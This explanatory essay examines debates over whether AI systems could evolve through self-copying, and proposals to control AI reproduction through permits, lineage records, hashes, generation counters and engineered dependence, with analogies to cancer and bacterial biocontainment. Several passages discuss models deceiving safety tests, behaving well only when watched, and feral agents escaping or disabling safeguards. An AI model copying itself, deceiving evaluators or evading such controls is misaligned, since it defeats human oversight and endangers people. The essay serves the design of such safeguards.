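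Tests are even less useful if a model behaves well only when it is being tested. Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish system that understood its situation might try to undermine its own domestication, but they object that this assumes the selfishness that the evolutionary argument is supposed to explain. For deception to evolve, deceptive models would have to leave more successors than honest ones over many generations, and developers would have to fail to select against them. Boudry thinks the opposite happens, because companies retrain models that deceive people. He thinks that in most reported cases of deception, a language model is continuing a story in which deception makes sense.

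Müller and colleagues reply that deception gives a system leverage over people whether it evolved or came from training. This is convincing as far as safety is concerned, because if a model learned from novels to hide its mistakes, the tests would still give the wrong result and people would still copy it. Boudry himself says that even the appearance of deception can be worrying. His argument counts against the idea that AI has already evolved a selfish interest in deceiving people, but does not show that the tests are reliable.

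### Selection by everyone else

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so many people can influence which models get copied. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue, in a passage that Boudry quotes, that companies may select for docility while later users select for other traits. A social media platform might prefer models that hold people's attention, and a criminal might prefer ones that are good at attacking computers. The companies' initial selection for docility would then give only limited protection.

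Boudry agrees that this could happen, but he would blame the harm on human intentions rather than blind evolution. He compares such people to tobacco companies, which made cigarettes as addictive as they could to make money, a motive that explains the result without any appeal to evolution. This is a reasonable point about causes, and it suggests that governments should act against the people responsible. But it does not make the population safe, because thousands of breeders can produce harmful lineages without any of them losing control.

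Breeders also may not have chosen the trait that spreads. Boudry and Friederich explain that Darwin used "unconscious selection" for an intermediate case in which people favour certain animals without planning to change the breed. A user who keeps the most agreeable assistant may be selecting for flattery without realising it. If most users do this, differences in their other tastes won't prevent flattery from spreading. The variety of tastes that Boudry finds reassuring helps only with traits on which people's preferences differ.

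### The exchange of July 2026

The dispute continued in PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, which had published *Evolvable AI* in April 2026. Boudry sent the journal a short version of his criticisms, and Müller and colleagues replied on 2 July. They invoked the precautionary principle, the idea that scientific uncertainty does not justify postponing cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible damage. They argue that when the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, people should prepare for the worst outcome experts consider possible.

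Boudry responded on his blog that precaution can also do harm. His example is governments that suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine for fear of blood clots, although COVID itself caused far more clots. He allows that catastrophic and irreversible risks may deserve special treatment, but he doubts that technical AI experts are the best judges of whether a machine would have goals of its own. He would rather hear more from biologists and psychologists on that question. Müller and Szathmáry are biologists, so appeals to expertise are unlikely to settle the disagreement.

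The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Müller and colleagues treat breeding and uncontrolled evolution as different processes, and they accept that there is no consensus on how great the threat is. They think breeding could go wrong and open the way to an ecosystem, and that this could happen soon. Boudry thinks current methods are not bringing people close to that point. Rana and Singh proposed an "evolvability risk assessment" of agentic systems in PNAS on 10 July, which could at least give the two sides something to measure.

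Boudry makes concessions that limit how reassuring his argument is. He thinks some AI systems will plausibly go feral eventually, by accident or because somebody releases them on purpose. He also accepts that trying to remove them would favour the variants that are hardest to remove, though he expects the resulting arms race to be survivable. He therefore supports a proposal by Müller and colleagues to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents into the wild.

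## The view that people must control all AI reproduction

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want people to control every way AI systems reproduce, before any system can evolve on its own. This goes much further than a ban on release and would apply even inside the companies that build the systems.

### Three places to break the evolutionary loop

Natural selection requires copying, inherited differences and unequal success. To counter each in turn, Müller and colleagues propose restricting replication, treating model variants as genetic material, and changing selection so that it disfavours deception and loss of control. The Brighter Side of News describes these measures in *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*.

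Gating replication means an AI system needs a person's approval before it deploys a copy or starts hosting itself. Treating variants as genetic material means developers track where adapters and merges come from and review them before anyone builds on them. A merge combines the weights of two or more models, so a fault in one parent can reach descendants whose developers have never heard of that parent.

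To change what selection rewards, Müller and colleagues would test systems routinely and make deception costly. As an illustration, suppose deceptive assistants please their users and therefore get 20% more copies than honest ones. Before each round of copying, a test catches a share d of the deceptive assistants and blocks them. The test never blocks an honest one. The fitness of the deceptive assistants relative to honest ones is then

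1.2 × (1 − d)

which falls below one when d is greater than 1/6, or about 17%. A fairly poor test can therefore make deception rarer. But the deceptive assistants that pass the test become the parents of the next generation, and they may have inherited whatever helped them pass.

Harris (2026) models a related form of partial control, in which AI systems design their own descendants while people decide how much computing power each program gets. This lets people influence which programs multiply without having to write them.

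Perfect control of any one of copying, inheritance or selection would be enough to stop evolution. No real control is perfect, which is a good reason to control all three. Müller and colleagues also want licences, staged releases, outside audits and ways for people to override a system.

### Why control would have to be central and complete

According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the paper calls for centralised human control of AI reproduction that is "absolute and complete". The main reason given is that any imperfect control selects most strongly for traits that help a system escape that control.

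The case for central control is that hosting companies acting separately may fail to limit reproduction. Suppose 100 companies each decide whether to accept copies that nobody has authorised. If 99 refuse, agents can still multiply at the hundredth, so the most permissive company determines whether unauthorised copying is possible. If each company instead caps an agent at 1,000 copies and nobody adds up the totals, one lineage can reach 100,000 copies without breaking any company's rule.

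Müller and colleagues also argue that people and AI systems use some of the same resources, so an efficient replicator will sooner or later take resources that people need to survive. The Brighter Side of News reports that they compare this to cyanobacteria, which unintentionally made much of the planet hostile to earlier organisms when their photosynthesis changed the atmosphere. "Sooner or later" could be a very long time, and the argument assumes that nothing else stops the population from growing first.

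These dangers don't depend on human-level intelligence. The rabies virus has no brain, but it changes mammals' behaviour in ways that help it spread. *Robot Evolution* argues that physical robots with the intelligence of an animal could also do serious harm, especially if they cooperated as ants and wasps do. Regulators may therefore act too late if they wait for AI to match human intelligence.

Müller and colleagues, in their reply to Boudry, compare the situation with AI to the time before COVID-19. They say people knew all conceivable routes by which new animal diseases could reach humans, and that stricter regulation could have constrained those routes. Boudry doubts that anyone could have listed every route in advance. He thinks a ban on markets selling exotic animals would have been sensible but would only have reduced the risk. He expects it to be just as hard to foresee which feral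 AI systems will cause trouble, let alone close every route to them.

Boudry is probably right about this, and it is a serious problem for anyone who demands complete control. Partial control is still useful, because stopping most unauthorised copies reduces the number of lineages that have a chance to adapt. However, even a low failure rate can matter if the authorised population keeps growing.

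### When a system needs these controls

Most software, such as a spreadsheet, can't evolve, and requiring a permit for every copy would be pointless. Rana and Singh therefore want regulators to ask of an AI system, "Can this system become a lineage?" They list five properties to assess, which the last column of the table applies to an imaginary coding assistant.

| Property | What regulators would look for | The imaginary assistant |
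|---|---|---|
| Replication | The system can copy itself or start new instances | No, its user starts every instance |
| Inheritance | Prompts, memories, adapters, tools, code or policies persist | Yes, later instances read its notes |
| Variation | The system can change through rewriting, further training, merging or new tools | Yes, it edits its notes |
| Selection | Rewards, benchmarks, popularity, survival or evasion favour some variants | Yes, users keep the versions they like |
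| Access to an environment | The system can use browsers, command lines, cloud services, robots or an institution's workflows | Yes, it has a command line |

The assistant has four of the five properties, but people still do all the copying, so it remains in a breeder scenario. If its developer let it start its own instances, it would have all five, so that small product update could matter more to regulators than a large gain in intelligence.

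Rana and Singh give Continual Harness as an example of why this is becoming urgent. In this 2026 system, an agent improves its prompt, skills, memory and helper agents during one uninterrupted run. A safety test of the version that started the run might provide little information about the version running a week later.

For powerful agents, they want developers to keep lineage records. These would cover prompts, memory, tools, adapters, merges, deployment settings and the reward models used in training. They would also tie release to six conditions:

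- The agent can't acquire cloud computing on its own.
- It can't deploy itself without supervision.
- Each variant carries a digital signature that somebody can revoke.
- The agent runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what it can reach.
- An independent system logs its high-risk uses of tools.
- Developers specify shutdown tests in advance, and check that the agent still accepts correction in conditions unlike those of its training.

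Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds, but most of theirs are yes-or-no conditions. They don't say how many of the five properties should trigger the rules or how reliably an agent has to pass a shutdown test, and auditors would need both numbers before they could fail anyone.

### One copying request, step by step

Cadotte advises settling copying, inheritance and resources in advance. That advice and the measures from Müller and colleagues and Rana and Singh are enough to work out how a permit system might handle one request. In a hypothetical example, a coding agent has to update software for a hospital and requests three copies of itself to share the work.

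1. **The request.** The agent asks for three copies for six hours. It can't start them itself, because the launch service accepts only signed permits.
2. **Authorisation.** A named employee approves the request. The permit says that the copies may not make further copies. Without this condition, three copies that each made three more, which did the same again, would add up to 39 agents.
3. **Inheritance.** The launch service loads the approved weights, instructions and tools, and checks their hashes. The parent's notes about the hospital's software go through a separate review. The copies inherit no adapter of unknown origin.
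4. **Resources.** Each copy gets a fixed amount of computing power and access to one part of the software. It gets no payment details and no password that would let it rent another computer.
5. **The record.** A registry that the agents can't edit stores the parent's identity, the approver's name, the location of each copy and everything the copy inherited.
6. **Revocation.** The permits expire after six hours, and the hosts stop the copies. If somebody finds a fault earlier, the registry shows which copies share it. Staff then have to delete saved versions too, and check any notes that the copies left for other agents.

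The last step is the hardest, because stopping a program doesn't undo what it has passed on. If another agent has already read a faulty note from that program, the note may survive in a lineage with entirely different weights.

Cadotte shows how a developer could estimate the cost of enforcing such a system. In his hypothetical service, 100 authorised agents work in two pools. Each makes one attempt to create a successor before it leaves, with at most a 75% chance of producing an authorised one. The expected number of agents falls by at least a quarter per generation, so the expected number of attempts over the whole run is at most

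100 / (1 − 0.75) = 400

An attempt in pool 1 has a 1% chance of producing an unauthorised successor, which takes four units of work to quarantine. In pool 2 the chance is 5% and the work is one unit. The expected work per attempt is 0.04 units in pool 1 and 0.05 in pool 2, so the expected total for 400 attempts is at most 400 × 0.05, or 20 units. This assumes that the service quarantines every unauthorised successor before it reproduces. If the service also admits one new authorised agent from outside in every generation, the expected total grows without limit.

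Human approval is also hard to scale. A company that started a million instances a day and spent one minute reviewing each request would need more than 2,000 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. In practice, people would have to approve whole classes of copies in advance. For example, a short-lived exact copy with no notes could start automatically, while a copy with a new adapter would need a person's approval. This seems sensible, but human control would then depend mostly on how people defined the classes, and much less on reviewing individual requests.

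### How bodies restrict reproduction

Multicellular bodies have the same problem. Any of their cells can, in principle, multiply in ways that harm the body, and selection among cells favours those that do. Cadotte draws on biologists who explain how bodies control this competition.

Many cells lose the ability to divide when they take on a specialised role. An equivalent AI worker could write code but couldn't start new instances. Animals also set apart certain cells, called the germ line, for reproduction. Developers could similarly build every successor from a protected reference copy, while letting thousands of working agents learn and change.

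Bodies also remove cells through programmed cell death, in which a cell destroys itself in an orderly way. An expiring permit works similarly, because the agent stops unless somebody renews the permit. The permit has one advantage, which is that the system can run on computers the agent can't access, whereas the machinery for cell death is inside the cell, where a mutation can disable it.

Finally, members of a group can police one another. The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank explained the logic in *Mutual Policing and Repression of Competition in the Evolution of Cooperative Groups* (1995). Let z be how hard one member competes for a share of the group's resources, from 0 to 1, and let z̄ be the group's average. The member's success is

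w = (z / z̄) × (1 − z̄)

The first factor is its share, which grows as it competes harder. The second is what the whole group produces, which shrinks as the members spend more effort competing. Let r be relatedness, which is 1 if the members of a group always share the same trait and 0 if they are no more alike than strangers. Selection then settles at

z = 1 − r

When r is 0.25, the members compete at a level of 0.75 and the group produces only a quarter of what it could. When r is 1, the members gain nothing by competing.

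Frank then lets members pay a cost to suppress competition, which evens out their shares. If c is the cost of policing at full strength, on the same scale as a member's share, policing can start to spread when r is above zero and

c < 1 − r

This is true for any cost below 0.75 when r is 0.25, but only for costs below 0.1 when r is 0.9. Policing is therefore most useful in groups with some conflict to suppress, so it would help a mixed population of AI agents more than exact copies of one model. But the police in Frank's model protect their own group. A well-policed population of agents could cooperate closely with each other and still take resources from people, unless people made further copying depend on how the agents treated humans.

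### Cancer as a failure of control

Cancer starts inside a body that already regulates cell division, specialisation, death, location and access to resources, and whose immune system detects abnormal cells. A lineage of cells can still acquire changes that let it escape these controls. About four in ten Americans are diagnosed with cancer at some point in their lives.

Cadotte uses cancer to distinguish suppression from closure. Suppression limits how much a lineage grows or how long it lasts. Closure restricts every route by which descendants can arise, inherit traits and reproduce again. For AI agents, those routes include copying files, branching off from a running system, launching another instance, moving to a new host, building a successor and inheriting another agent's working notes. A developer who protects the weights but not the notes therefore achieves suppression at best.

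Even the germ line isn't a perfect barrier. One cancer has outlived the dog in which it arose by thousands of years because its cells spread to other dogs during mating, bypassing the germ line.

Biology supports complete control more than central control. Cells respond to local signals, neighbouring tissue restrains them, and the immune system removes some abnormal ones, but no organ approves each cell division. These controls work together partly because nearly all the cells descend from one fertilised egg and so start with almost the same genes. Companies and governments have no such common origin, which may be why Müller and colleagues want somebody in charge. Evolution also had hundreds of millions of years to improve the body's defences, and each failure killed only one animal, whereas people may not get many attempts at controlling AI reproduction.

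### Existing rules on autonomous replication

Current rules mostly require AI companies to look for dangerous capabilities. Few address self-copying directly, and the clearest prohibitions are in non-binding statements.

- **European Union.** The AI Act of 2024 mentions models that copy themselves in its discussion of systemic risks. Developers of general-purpose models that pose such risks must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The act doesn't ban self-replication or require a permit for each copy.
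- **California.** The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. These include a model that evades the control of its developer or user and causes enough death or damage.
- **Google DeepMind.** Version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework (2026) sets capability levels. According to Cadotte, the company accepts the risk of further development and deployment if a model reaches none of them. Its AI Control Roadmap (2026) goes further into populations. It considers large numbers of copies, goals that pass into later models, inventories of agents, and the shutdown of instances along with their helpers.
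- **OpenAI.** The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework puts autonomous replication among its research categories. The company studies these, but does not set the formal thresholds that it uses for biological or cyber capabilities.
- **International statements.** In Beijing in March 2024, scientists from China and Western countries called for a rule that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. In September 2025, the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree on international limits by the end of 2026, and its organisers gave self-replication as one example.

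Rana and Singh think that frameworks such as the AI Act remain necessary but don't identify when a system becomes a population of lasting, changeable agents on which selection can act. This criticism is fair, because a company could evaluate every model it released without knowing how many descendants its agents had or what those descendants had inherited.

### Open weights, absent states and deliberate release

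Central control is most plausible while a few companies keep their models on their own servers. A permit system can do little about weights that anyone can download. The developer can revoke a model's signature, but copies that people have already downloaded will still work. Stopping those copies depends on someone else refusing to run them, and there may be no one to refuse if the model is small enough for a home computer.

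A regulator could prevent the release of powerful weights, or delay it until tests showed that agents built on them couldn't sustain themselves. This would come close to the control Müller and colleagues want, but it would also take useful tools away from researchers and small companies. A milder rule would let people copy models freely and restrict only copying that an agent starts. It would be easier to accept, but would still allow thousands of users to breed variants without keeping records.

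Agents that consist of a few text files are easier to control if they rely on a commercial model, because the company that supplies the model can cut off a lineage without finding the files. The company loses that option if the agents switch to an open-weight model on hardware they can already use.

If agents are profitable, a state that stays outside an agreement on AI reproduction can attract business by letting them copy themselves with few restrictions. Other governments could watch for large data centres, which are expensive and need a lot of electricity. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that rival states could deter one another from a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage AI projects. Such a threat might deter a government that has data centres to lose, but it would do little to stop a lineage of agents spread over thousands of ordinary computers.

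Deliberate release is the hardest case, because the person releasing the agents has already decided to ignore the rules. Cadotte points out that released agents could spread beyond the reach of their developer's safeguards, although hosts and network operators would still affect which agents could replicate. A permit system would therefore help mainly if hosts refused unsigned agents by default. Investigators might also learn from lineage records which weights and tools the agents started with. Neither measure would help much if the agents found enough computers whose owners didn't check the agents running on them.

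### Bostrom's global coordinator

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that evolution doesn't necessarily favour what people value. Digital minds that worked constantly and had no interest in play, friendship or art might outcompete those that cared about them. The successful minds might not even be conscious. A society could tax them and subsidise the kinds it valued, but it would then fall behind societies that didn't.

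Suppose two countries start with equal populations of agents. One lets its population grow by 5% a month, while the other limits growth to 3% to preserve something people care about. After five years, the first country has about 3.2 times as many agents. If military or economic power depends on the number of agents, the second country has a strong reason to give up its policy.

Bostrom concluded that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could control harmful evolution in the long run. It would have to be strong enough to prevent outside challenges and internal breakdown, and it would have to act before the harmful types became too powerful to restrain. It wouldn't have to manage every detail of life, and many cultures and kinds of mind could exist under it, provided none could restart the competition.

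The argument is convincing if the competition is severe and lasts indefinitely. It is weaker if ordinary treaties can keep competitive pressure low, or if the traits people value also help agents compete. For example, customers might prefer agents they can trust, in which case a country could have trustworthy agents without sacrificing growth.

The main objection is that a power able to stop all unauthorised copying everywhere would itself be extremely dangerous. It would need to know who was running which programs and be able to shut them down, and it could use the same abilities against critics or rival companies. Such a power, called a singleton, could be a dictatorship as well as a democratic world government. People can leave a badly governed country, and other countries can put pressure on it, but neither remedy exists if one power governs everyone. A singleton could also approve a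 model with a hidden fault by mistake, and the fault would then spread further than if a single company had made the same mistake.

People could reduce this danger by separating the power to authorise copying from the power to stop it. For instance, a new lineage might need signatures from several countries, while any one of them could suspend it. No single government could then approve an army of agents for itself. But each could also suspend its rivals' harmless agents, so the countries would need a court or some other way to overrule suspensions. Whoever controlled that process would have much of the power the arrangement was meant to divide.

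## The view that limits can be built into the replicators

If a replicator couldn't evolve, or couldn't reproduce outside a place people had prepared for it, nobody would need a world authority to watch every computer. The idea of building in such limits comes mainly from nanotechnology, where researchers worried about microscopic machines that could build copies of themselves from their surroundings. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) quote a 1986 warning by the engineer Eric Drexler that such machines could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days".

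The nanotechnology researchers Freitas and Merkle think artificial replicators can be designed to be safe. They call a replicator "inherently safe" if its design keeps it from surviving mutation or evolving, and if it doesn't compete with living things for resources. They want governments to prohibit all other artificial replicators.

### The Foresight guidelines

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes nanotechnology, held a workshop in 1999 to work out rules for such machines. Freitas and Merkle helped draft the resulting guidelines, under which an artificial replicator must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Under the guidelines, developers should also discourage evolution, copy information without errors, limit how far replicators multiply, and keep them traceable.

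*Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006) suggests several features that developers could combine to limit replicators. They include encrypted instructions, a record of every replication, termination dates, and a dependence on broadcast signals or on an artificial "vitamin" that doesn't occur in nature. The paper also notes that Freitas and Merkle described 137 design properties of replicators, and that developers could build a control into each.

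This view rests on the fact that natural selection needs variation. Von Neumann wanted to know how machines could become more complex over generations, so he designed his self-copying machine to survive some mutations. Freitas and Merkle argue that engineers who don't want evolution can leave that ability out, which also makes the machine simpler. Living things tolerate small changes because they evolved. The parts of a designed machine have to fit together precisely, so a random change will usually break it.

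Freitas and Merkle also argue that most products don't need to reproduce. A factory can make medical devices for use inside the body, and those devices will be smaller and simpler if they can't copy themselves. They also note that people have lived with replicators for thousands of years, from yeast and cattle to the engineered bacteria that have made human insulin since 1982. But people have also lived with plague and smallpox, so this history is better evidence that replicators are useful than that they are safe.

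Nobody has built the kind of machine the guidelines cover. The arguments for the designs come from engineering, and the best experimental evidence comes from microbes.

### Copies that fail if anything changes

Freitas and Merkle suggest that self-replicating robots use a checksum, a simpler relative of the hash, as an activation key. If the checksum were wrong, construction would stop, or the copy would mark itself for disposal or self-destruct. However, the check is part of the machine, so a fault could disable it.

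The encryption in the Foresight guidelines avoids this weakness. The machine stores its blueprint encrypted so that a single copying error turns all of it into nonsense. A damaged copy then has no plans to build from.

Random errors are even less of a problem in software. If a file is checked against a 256-bit hash, a randomly damaged copy has about a 1 in 10⁷⁷ chance of passing. Such a check would even have stopped the garbled comment that Hintze's small language models passed down, because harmless changes also alter the hash.

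But offspring can inherit things that aren't in the blueprint. Freitas and Merkle describe a badly built robot arm that tends to build other arms with the same fault, although the blueprint is correct. They compare this to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold without any change in DNA. An AI agent's notes can also pass on faults this way if the integrity check doesn't cover them. If the check does cover them, the agent can't hand down anything it has learned.

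Freitas and Merkle list three features that make a replicator less safe: learning from varied sources, passing a versatile memory to its offspring, and exchanging information with other kinds of replicators. Many people want AI agents to do all three.

### Limits on the number of generations

Freitas and Merkle propose a "fertility test", which determines whether a replicator's offspring can make further copies. If they can't, replication stops after one generation. An engineer could allow more generations by giving each agent a counter that starts at, say, five and falls by one with each generation.

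A cap on generations limits evolution more than it limits population size. A variant that starts at 1% of the population with a 20% advantage in copying reaches only about 2.5% in five generations, compared with 28% in 20. But if every agent makes 100 copies, five generations produce more than ten billion agents. A developer who wants a small population must therefore also limit how many copies each agent makes.

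The counter is also a heritable trait. If one copy has a counter that never falls, its descendants continue while every other lineage dies out on schedule, so selection strongly favours the fault. Human cells have a rough counter in the caps on their chromosomes, which shorten as the cells divide. Most cancers get past this limit by switching on an enzyme that rebuilds the caps. It would be safer to keep the count outside the agent, with whatever service authorises new copies.

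If all copies inherit the same calendar date for termination, the whole lineage stops on that day, however many generations it has gone through. If each copy instead gets a new 30-day limit, the lineage can continue forever. Either version needs a clock that the agent can't change.

### Instructions from a central computer

Living cells and von Neumann's machine contain complete plans for building themselves, but in the "broadcast architecture" a central computer holds the plans. The computer sends one simple instruction at a time to many tiny constructors, which carry it out together. A long enough sequence of instructions produces new constructors. Because the constructors don't store the instructions, they can't build anything once the signal stops.

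*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes Merkle's 1992 description of these constructors as "gutless wonders", able to follow little more than an order to move an arm one nanometre to the left. Freitas and Merkle compare them to ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins. A cell can have up to ten million ribosomes, which follow instructions that originate in the DNA. The comparison shows that the method works for manufacturing, but a cell contains both its ribosomes and its DNA, so it can still multiply. The broadcast architecture gets its safety from keeping the computer outside the constructors, under people's direct control.

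Agents that rely on a commercial language model are similarly dependent, since the company can cut them off. But a constructor stores nothing from the broadcast, whereas an agent can save the model's answers, including working software, and may therefore need the company less with every task it completes. A broadcast also gives its sender great power, which is a good reason to encrypt the instructions so that the constructors ignore signals from anyone else.

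### Kill switches and natural nutrients

Geneticists have used engineered dependence since the early days of gene cloning. *Recent advances in synthetic biosafety* describes an early strain of the bacterium *E. coli*, χ1776, that couldn't make two substances it needed to survive, so laboratories had to supply them.

Other organisms make many of the nutrients that engineered microbes are designed to depend on. *Synthetic biology approaches to biological containment* notes that an escaped microbe may find both the nutrient and the genes for making it in its surroundings. In *Biocontainment of genetically modified organisms by synthetic protein design*, Mandell, Lajoie and colleagues (2015) tested whether microbes could find the nutrients. They grew bacteria that depended on natural nutrients in a broth containing the remains of dead *E. coli*, and the bacteria found enough there to multiply.

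Other researchers have used kill switches. In a common design, a microbe carries a gene for a toxin and another for the antidote, and it stops making the antidote when it leaves the laboratory. A mutation can defeat the switch by breaking the toxin gene. If a little toxin leaks out in the laboratory, cells with a broken switch will grow faster there, so they may become common before anything escapes. *Decision pathways for genetically modified phosphate-solubilizing bacteria* explains that the risk depends on the mutation rate and population size. A switch that relies on one gene will almost certainly fail somewhere in a population big enough for use in a field.

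The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) recommends an escape frequency below 10⁻⁸, or fewer than one escapee per 100 million cells that could form a colony, according to *A robust yeast biocontainment system with two-layered regulation switch*. *An engineered bacterium auxotrophic for an unnatural amino acid* describes *E. coli* that could make the antidote to their own toxin only when supplied with a synthetic amino acid. About one escapee arose per 71,000 cell divisions. *A novel vaccine strategy using quick and easy conversion of bacterial pathogens*, by the same researchers, calls this rate too high by the NIH standard.

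### Bacteria that need a synthetic nutrient

Mandell and colleagues wanted bacteria that couldn't live without a substance that doesn't exist in nature. They chose bipA, a synthetic amino acid larger than any that cells naturally use to build proteins. They took a strain of *E. coli* in which one three-letter "word" of the genetic code no longer had its usual meaning and made that word stand for bipA. They then redesigned several enzymes the bacteria needed to survive, so that each would fold properly only with bipA at its core.

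Bacteria with one redesigned enzyme sometimes escaped, so the researchers combined two. The best combination showed no growth without bipA for three days, but a few colonies appeared between the fourth and seventh days. The researchers sequenced three of these escapees, and all three had lost the use of Lon, an enzyme that destroys badly folded proteins. Losing Lon weakened both safeguards at once, because the faulty versions of the redesigned enzymes then lasted long enough to do their jobs.

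After the researchers made it harder for the bacteria to substitute ordinary amino acids for bipA, they saw no escapees in 14 days. The often quoted figure of 2.2 × 10⁻¹² is the detection limit of that test, so the true escape frequency could be anywhere below it.

Two more papers report on synthetic dependence in other bacteria. *Titrating bacterial growth and chemical biosynthesis* describes tests of *Bacillus subtilis* with a different synthetic amino acid, and *A modular toolkit for theophylline-dependent synthetic auxotrophs via riboswitch-gated essential genes* describes tests of 18 strains that needed theophylline, an asthma drug.

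| Safeguard | Measured escape frequency | Below the NIH limit of 10⁻⁸? |
|---|---|---|
| Toxin, with an antidote that needs a synthetic amino acid | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ per cell division | No |
| Essential genes that need theophylline | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁵, mostly detection limits | Not shown |
| One natural nutrient (Mandell) | 8.97 × 10⁻⁹ | Yes, just |
| Two natural nutrients (Mandell) | 8.79 × 10⁻⁹ | Yes, just |
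| Synthetic amino acid, *B. subtilis* | Below 3.67 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Yes |
| Two or three enzymes that need bipA (Mandell) | None seen, detection limit 2.2 × 10⁻¹² | Yes |

The tests differed in length and method, so small differences between rows mean little. Still, requiring a second natural nutrient added almost no protection. If the two safeguards had failed independently, the second should have cut the escape frequency enormously.

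Bacteria can also escape by picking up working genes from their neighbours. Mandell and colleagues placed the redesigned genes far apart, so that a bacterium would have to replace a large part of its genome to escape this way, and would probably lose its other engineered traits too. They conclude that a low escape frequency in the laboratory is "necessary but insufficient", because the outside world contains nutrients and genes that a laboratory dish does not.

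### How escape risk grows with the number of copies

If each copy escapes with probability p, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one escape among N copies is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

which is close to pN when pN is small. As an illustration, take the ten billion agents that five generations of 100 copies each would produce. If one copy in a trillion escapes, pN is 0.01, and the chance of at least one escape is about 1%. If one in 100 million escapes, which is the NIH limit, the expected number of escapes is 100. The chance of having none is then about 4 in 10⁴⁴, so an escape is practically certain.

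A standard strict enough for a laboratory flask can therefore be useless for a large population. N also includes every copy ever made, so the risk keeps growing even in a population that stays the same size. A million agents that each replace themselves every hour would produce ten billion copies in about 14 months.

Whether safeguards fail independently matters at least as much as how often each one fails. Suppose a developer uses two safeguards, each of which fails in one copy in a million. If the failures are independent, both fail in one copy in a trillion, and the risk of an escape among ten billion copies is 1%. Now suppose that a single fault, present in one copy in 100 million, disables both. An escape is again practically certain, although each safeguard still fails in only about one copy in a million. The loss of Lon was a fault of this kind.

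### Whether the limits would hold for AI agents

Hashes catch random copying errors, so AI agents are in this respect much easier to contain than bacteria. But the argument that a designed machine is too brittle to evolve covers only random errors. Freitas and Merkle contrast these with the "cognitive manipulations" of human designers, who can jump from one working design to a very different one. An agent that writes software can do this too, and so can a person who wants to change the agent. Model weights aren't especially brittle either. Developers often train them a little further, or round them off to save memory, and the model still works.

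Someone who alters a copy on purpose can also calculate a new hash for it. The check is useful only if the reference hash, or the key for signing it, is kept where the agent and its helpers can't reach it. The computer that runs the copy also has to reject files that fail the check, and its owner may not want it to.

Identical copies make independence very hard to achieve. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an agent's safeguards have a flaw that the agent could find and use. Either every copy has the flaw or none does, so the risk may be close to 5% for both ten copies and ten billion. But if the flaw exists, ten billion agents may be able to use it. Testing a million copies would not reveal the flaw if it appeared only in conditions that the test left out.

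Engineered dependence only partly transfers to AI. Electricity and computing power are like natural nutrients because many suppliers provide them. A secret key that unlocks the weights looks more like bipA, but cells use up bipA as they grow, whereas an agent that has seen a key can keep it and share it. An agent depends more strongly on a service that must do new work for every task, as long as no other service can do that work. An agent that switches to an open-weight model may keep its instructions and notes, so it could lose much less than a bacterium that replaces most of its genome.

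The escaped bacteria with two redesigned enzymes were also weak. They took nearly six hours or more to double, and ordinary *E. coli* quickly outcompeted them. An agent that lost access to a powerful model might be just as weak at first, but it could improve by switching again when somebody released a better open-weight model.

The reassuring claim that useful machines don't need to replicate is only partly true of AI. A company can start every copy of an agent itself, so its agents rarely need permission to replicate. But many of the skills that customers pay for also help an agent to copy itself. A free-living nanomachine, by contrast, would need abilities that a nanofactory has little commercial use for. According to an analysis that Freitas and Merkle quote, it would have to move, protect itself, carry its own plans and digest raw materials, as well as build things. Engineers would have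 to add those other abilities deliberately.

Built-in limits don't stop someone from releasing agents that lack them. Freitas and Merkle accept that a safe version of a technology doesn't prevent anyone from building a dangerous one, and they mention the hobbyists who spread computer viruses that other people wrote. They propose banning the dangerous designs, watching for violations and preparing defences. Jacobstein concedes that a determined and skilled adversary could get round most guidelines and built-in controls, and warns that even a 99.99% effective ban would not stop the groups that ignore it. If 10,000 groups could build self-copying agents, such a ban would fail to stop one of them, and that group might need to release only a single lineage.

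## The view that mutual dependence could give safety without control

People who ignore a ban on self-copying agents might still release agents that need other people to keep them running. In 1863 the writer Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat people kindly because the machines couldn't exist without them. If Butler was right, AI lineages might do best by keeping people well, even if nobody directed them. Bees and flowering plants benefit each other without either controlling the other, a relationship biologists call mutualism.

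However, a species that depends on another doesn't always help it. A tapeworm can't live without its host, but it does nothing for the host's health. An AI lineage would evolve to help people only if helping them left it with more successors than simply using them.

### How disasters could favour helpful agents

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, work out when mutual dependence would give safety without control. In their mathematical model, each agent either helps people or spends all its resources on copying itself. They call the helpful agents "aligned", referring to their behavior rather than their goals. The share of a lineage's agents that help, f, is heritable.

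One AI generation is a cycle of training and deployment, which takes roughly three months to a year. It works as follows:

1. In a normal generation, a self-directed agent leaves m successors. A helpful agent leaves m(1 − c), because helping costs it a fraction c of its resources.
2. With probability p, a disaster strikes instead. For example, a fault in the shared weights or a power failure stops every agent in the lineage at once.
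3. The lineage may be able to restore itself to some extent, which gives each agent a successors on average. If people decide to restore an agent, it leaves another h.
4. People restore a helpful agent with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. If s is 1, they never make a mistake. If s is 0.5, they might as well toss a coin.

The lineage's long-run growth rate per generation is then

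I(f) = p log[a + h(fs + (1 − f)(1 − s))] + (1 − p) log[m(1 − fc)]

The first square bracket contains the average number of successors after a disaster, and the second contains the average in a normal generation. The formula uses logarithms because growth compounds. A lineage that doubles 20 times and then loses every agent has nothing left, even if its average number of successors per generation was high.

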